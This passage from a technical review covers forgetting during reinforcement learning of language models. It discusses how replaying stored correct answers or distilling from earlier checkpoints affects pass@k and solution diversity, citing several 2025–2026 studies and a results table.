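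When an ability withheld from rehearsal declines, researchers could compare how fast the tuned model relearns it with how fast a control model pretrained without the ability learns it, though such a control is practical only at a small scale. If the tuned model relearned the ability much faster than the control learned it, and equally fast with and without rehearsal, then rehearsal had only kept the ability in use. If scores recovered on benchmarks close to the rehearsed material while $T_X$ stayed near zero, and the tuned model relearned the withheld abilities no faster than the control learned them, rehearsal would be hiding real losses.

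## Does replaying a model's own successes keep its range of solutions?

Rehearsal usually uses data from before the current training began. But a model also finds correct answers during reinforcement learning, and it may lose the ability to produce them by the end of training, so several groups have tried replaying those answers. Most of their evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where pass@k at large $k$ measures how many problems a model can still solve given many attempts.

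### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on an easy problem from 30% to 80% but lowers it on a hard one from 5% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 40%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%, because the model now usually fails all 64 attempts at the hard problem.

GRPO can easily produce this result. It only compares answers with each other, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. About a third of groups contain a correct answer when the success rate is 5%, but fewer than one in a hundred do when it is 0.1%. Meanwhile, training on the easy problem keeps changing weights that both problems depend on.

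*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports a simulation of this with 300 possible answers, including two sets of correct ones that earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one set became so rare that the model would produce, on average, fewer than one answer from it per group. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

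### The dispute over base models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but kept falling with 256 attempts (pass@256).

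With that many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap. They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely and added no new ones.

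Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a falling total can hide gains. They tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 256 times before training. The trained model solved some of these, but failed a larger number that it had solved before. The newly solved problems alone are weak evidence of new ability, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Another of their experiments is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current answers were wrong, using a method that, unlike GRPO, still penalises such answers. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

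Much of the loss in their ordinary runs came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have avoided that loss without any replay.

Results at a much larger scale also suggest that the base model does not set a fixed limit. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a trillion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. Yue and colleagues seem to have been right that standard training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but wrong to treat the base model's range as an upper limit.

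### Solutions that appear and disappear

A model can lose solutions it learned during training as well as those its base model had. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight copies of each model during training and had each copy answer every question once, always choosing the most likely next token. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions were answered correctly at some point in training but incorrectly at the end.

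The highest figures are misleading because they come from GPQA, which offers four options per question. A model that guessed at random each time would get 90% of these questions right at least once in eight tries. On two mathematics benchmarks, where guessing rarely works, the figures for reinforcement learning were 6.4% to 19.0%.

Li, Xu and colleagues then spread 64 attempts over the eight copies instead of using only the last one. This raised the share of solved problems by more than 19 percentage points on the AIME 2024 math competition and by 4 points on AIME 2025. Sampling from all eight copies recovers lost solutions, but a developer has to keep eight models running.

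### How fixed prompts produce changing data

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, by Jingyan Shen and colleagues, explains how a model can forget in this way although nobody changes its task. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers gives GRPO anything to learn from is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

because a group that is all right or all wrong has no differences in reward. With eight answers, this is 34% at a success rate of 5%, 99% at 50%, and 8% at 99%. As the model changes, prompts therefore move in and out of the data that affect it, even if the developer samples them evenly throughout. The answers change too, since the model writes them itself.

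To measure the damage, Shen and colleagues track the success rate $m(q,t)$ on each prompt $q$ at each checkpoint $t$, and the best rate so far, $m^*(q,t)$. They define

$$\text{attained gain}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[m^*(q,t)-m(q,0)\big],\qquad \text{unrecovered loss}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[m^*(q,t)-m(q,t)\big]$$

The change in pass@1 equals the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. If success on a prompt rises from 20% to 70% and then falls to 40%, the attained gain is 50 points and the unrecovered loss is 30, so pass@1 rises by only 20.

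Picking the best of several noisy estimates exaggerates both quantities. As a check, the best checkpoint was chosen using half of the sampled answers, and its success was measured on the other half. On training prompts, this still showed substantial loss in mathematics but little in coding.

Their main experiment isolates the effect of data order. They ran GRPO and collected the correct answers that had contributed to training. They then fine-tuned two fresh copies of the starting model on these answers, one in the original order and one in random order. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on coding, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with random order. Pass@64 was 71.2% with the original order and 77.6% with random order. Across six combinations of model and task, the original order always caused more unrecovered loss, and it gave a lower pass@64 in five.

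Only the order differed, so this is strong evidence that the order does harm. Keeping answers from groups that were all correct produced the same pattern, so the removal of mastered prompts from training isn't the only cause of the loss. The experiment can't show whether later training overwrote the earlier solutions. A model may solve problems in fewer ways late in reinforcement learning. If so, training in the original order ends with answers from a model whose solutions are less varied.

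### Replay during reinforcement learning

Random order isn't possible in live training, because it would need answers that the model hasn't produced yet. Shen and colleagues instead store each correct answer and add a term to the GRPO objective:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\nu}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\right]$$

Here $o$ is a stored answer to prompt $q$, $|o|$ is its length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The distribution $\nu$ favours prompts the model has recently done badly on and avoids those it has just replayed. The extra term has the same form as the one in InstructGPT but uses the model's own successes instead of web text.

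The table shows results on unseen problems, in per cent. In the logic puzzles, the model has to work out which speakers are lying. In the letter sums, it has to replace letters with digits so that an addition is correct.

| Task and model | Pass@1: before | RL | RL with replay | Pass@64: before | RL | RL with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
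| Letter sums, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
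| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |

In mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning alone lowered pass@64 every time, and replay prevented 60% to 92% of that drop. On both kinds of puzzle, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 even without replay, which is further evidence that it can extend what a model can solve.

Forgetting can stop learning altogether, as it did on the letter sums. After ordinary training, pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model solved each puzzle either almost always or never. Within about 150 steps, hardly any training prompt produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, and GRPO had nothing left to learn from. Replaying stored successes kept some of those prompts useful. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes another approach, in which the model retries prompts it once mastered. That should work while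 some attempts still succeed, but new attempts can't help GRPO once they all fail.

In mathematics and coding, replay also lowered the attained gain of every model. For Qwen3 8B, unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, but attained gain also fell, from 28.2 to 22.1. (On the logic puzzles attained gain stayed the same, and on the letter sums it nearly doubled.) More cautious training might have produced a similar trade-off. In mathematics, however, KL penalties of two strengths limited the gains and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. In coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of pass@64 but sharply limited learning. Shen and colleagues also tried judging new answers against a record of past rewards for the same prompt. This raised pass@1 in coding, but pass@64 stayed well below its level with replay, probably because a record of rewards doesn't contain the solutions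 that earned them.

### What replay keeps

Li, Galhotra and Cardie tested whether replay also protects correct solutions that aren't replayed. Before training, they sampled 128 solutions to each problem from the starting model and stored up to three distinct correct ones. They replayed a stored solution only when it had become less likely than before training. They counted a solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. With replay, the models forgot 0% to 4% of correct solutions, including solutions that weren't replayed and solutions to unseen questions, whereas ordinary GRPO caused severe forgetting.

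This threshold is very strict for long answers, because a drop of under 1% in each token's probability makes a 300-token solution ten times less likely. The results for variety were weaker. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, replay restored only about two fifths of the variety that GRPO had removed, even though pass@8 ended at 61.1%, above its starting level of 59.9%. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so the score can stay high even if the model has lost all its other ways of solving the problem.

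Constantly replaying every stored solution kept more variety but limited the model's improvement. Pass@1 was 38.5%, compared with 41.2% for selective replay and 37.9% for GRPO alone. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained only on mathematics.

### An earlier version as teacher

A developer who has kept an earlier version of a model can also use it as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the current model writes an answer, the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, and training moves the current model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the general method. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Thinking Machines fine-tunes a model on new material, then uses the version from before fine-tuning as the teacher to restore lost behaviour while keeping the new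 knowledge.

Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, used saved versions of a model from a single reinforcement learning run as teachers. In one run that trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, the final version solved 2,808 validation tasks, but at least three of the 100 saved versions had solved each of 4,553 tasks. Their method repeatedly picks as teacher the version that solves the most problems the current model fails. It then distils only on the current model's failed answers to problems where that teacher does better. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose by 2.6 to 7.4 points across three models. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 45.4%. A plain average of the saved weights reached 42.5%, and distillation without the filters reached 42.7%.

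On 2,000 validation questions, one repaired model regained 60 that an earlier version had solved but lost 45 others. Bian and colleagues didn't report pass@k at large $k$, so we can't tell from the higher accuracy whether the model's range of solutions recovered. Their training loss also covers only the tokens to which the current model already gives the highest probability, so it doesn't directly support lines of reasoning that the model now rarely produces.

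Neither Bian et al. nor Shen et al. compared distillation with replay. Replay can bring back a solution that the model no longer samples, but it needs a way to recognise correct answers. Distillation doesn't need one, though it can restore the teacher's faults along with its abilities.

### Learned preference rewards

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the closest result for a less clear-cut reward. Training on a judge's scores improved the model's knowledge, code and reasoning, but the model lost some useful conventions. Distillation from the version before that training recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks. The distillation prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, while the losses included extracting answers from a text. The recovery therefore extended well beyond the practised tasks, but distillation also changed behaviour that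 did not need repair.

Shen and colleagues' explanation should apply in part to RLHF, where the model also learns from its own changing answers. A learned reward rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so fewer prompts would drop out of training, but the answers would still drift. Ordinary DPO avoids this kind of drift because it uses a fixed set of answers.

Replay may nevertheless work less well when the reward is based on preferences. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, replaying a rare one doesn't reduce the reward. But if a reward model scores the rare answer slightly below a common one, the RLHF objective can make the rare answer almost disappear, and replay then has to counteract that objective. The developer would also have to decide how high an answer must score to count as a success, and might replay answers that the reward model overrates.

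Researchers could test this by running on-policy preference training from one SFT model with two versions of the same reward. One version would use the reward model's exact scores, and the other would round them to acceptable or unacceptable. They would run each version with and without replay of acceptable answers, and add runs with distillation from the SFT model. The test prompts should allow several kinds of good answer, such as different endings to a story, and people would list these kinds in advance. The researchers would then compare models that give acceptable answers equally often, counting how many of the listed kinds appear in 64 attempts at prompts that were never replayed.

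If replay preserved the range of answers under both rewards, Shen and colleagues' result would also hold for preferences. If it worked only with the rounded reward, small differences in score would be narrowing the model's range of answers, and the developer would need to change the reward or the objective.
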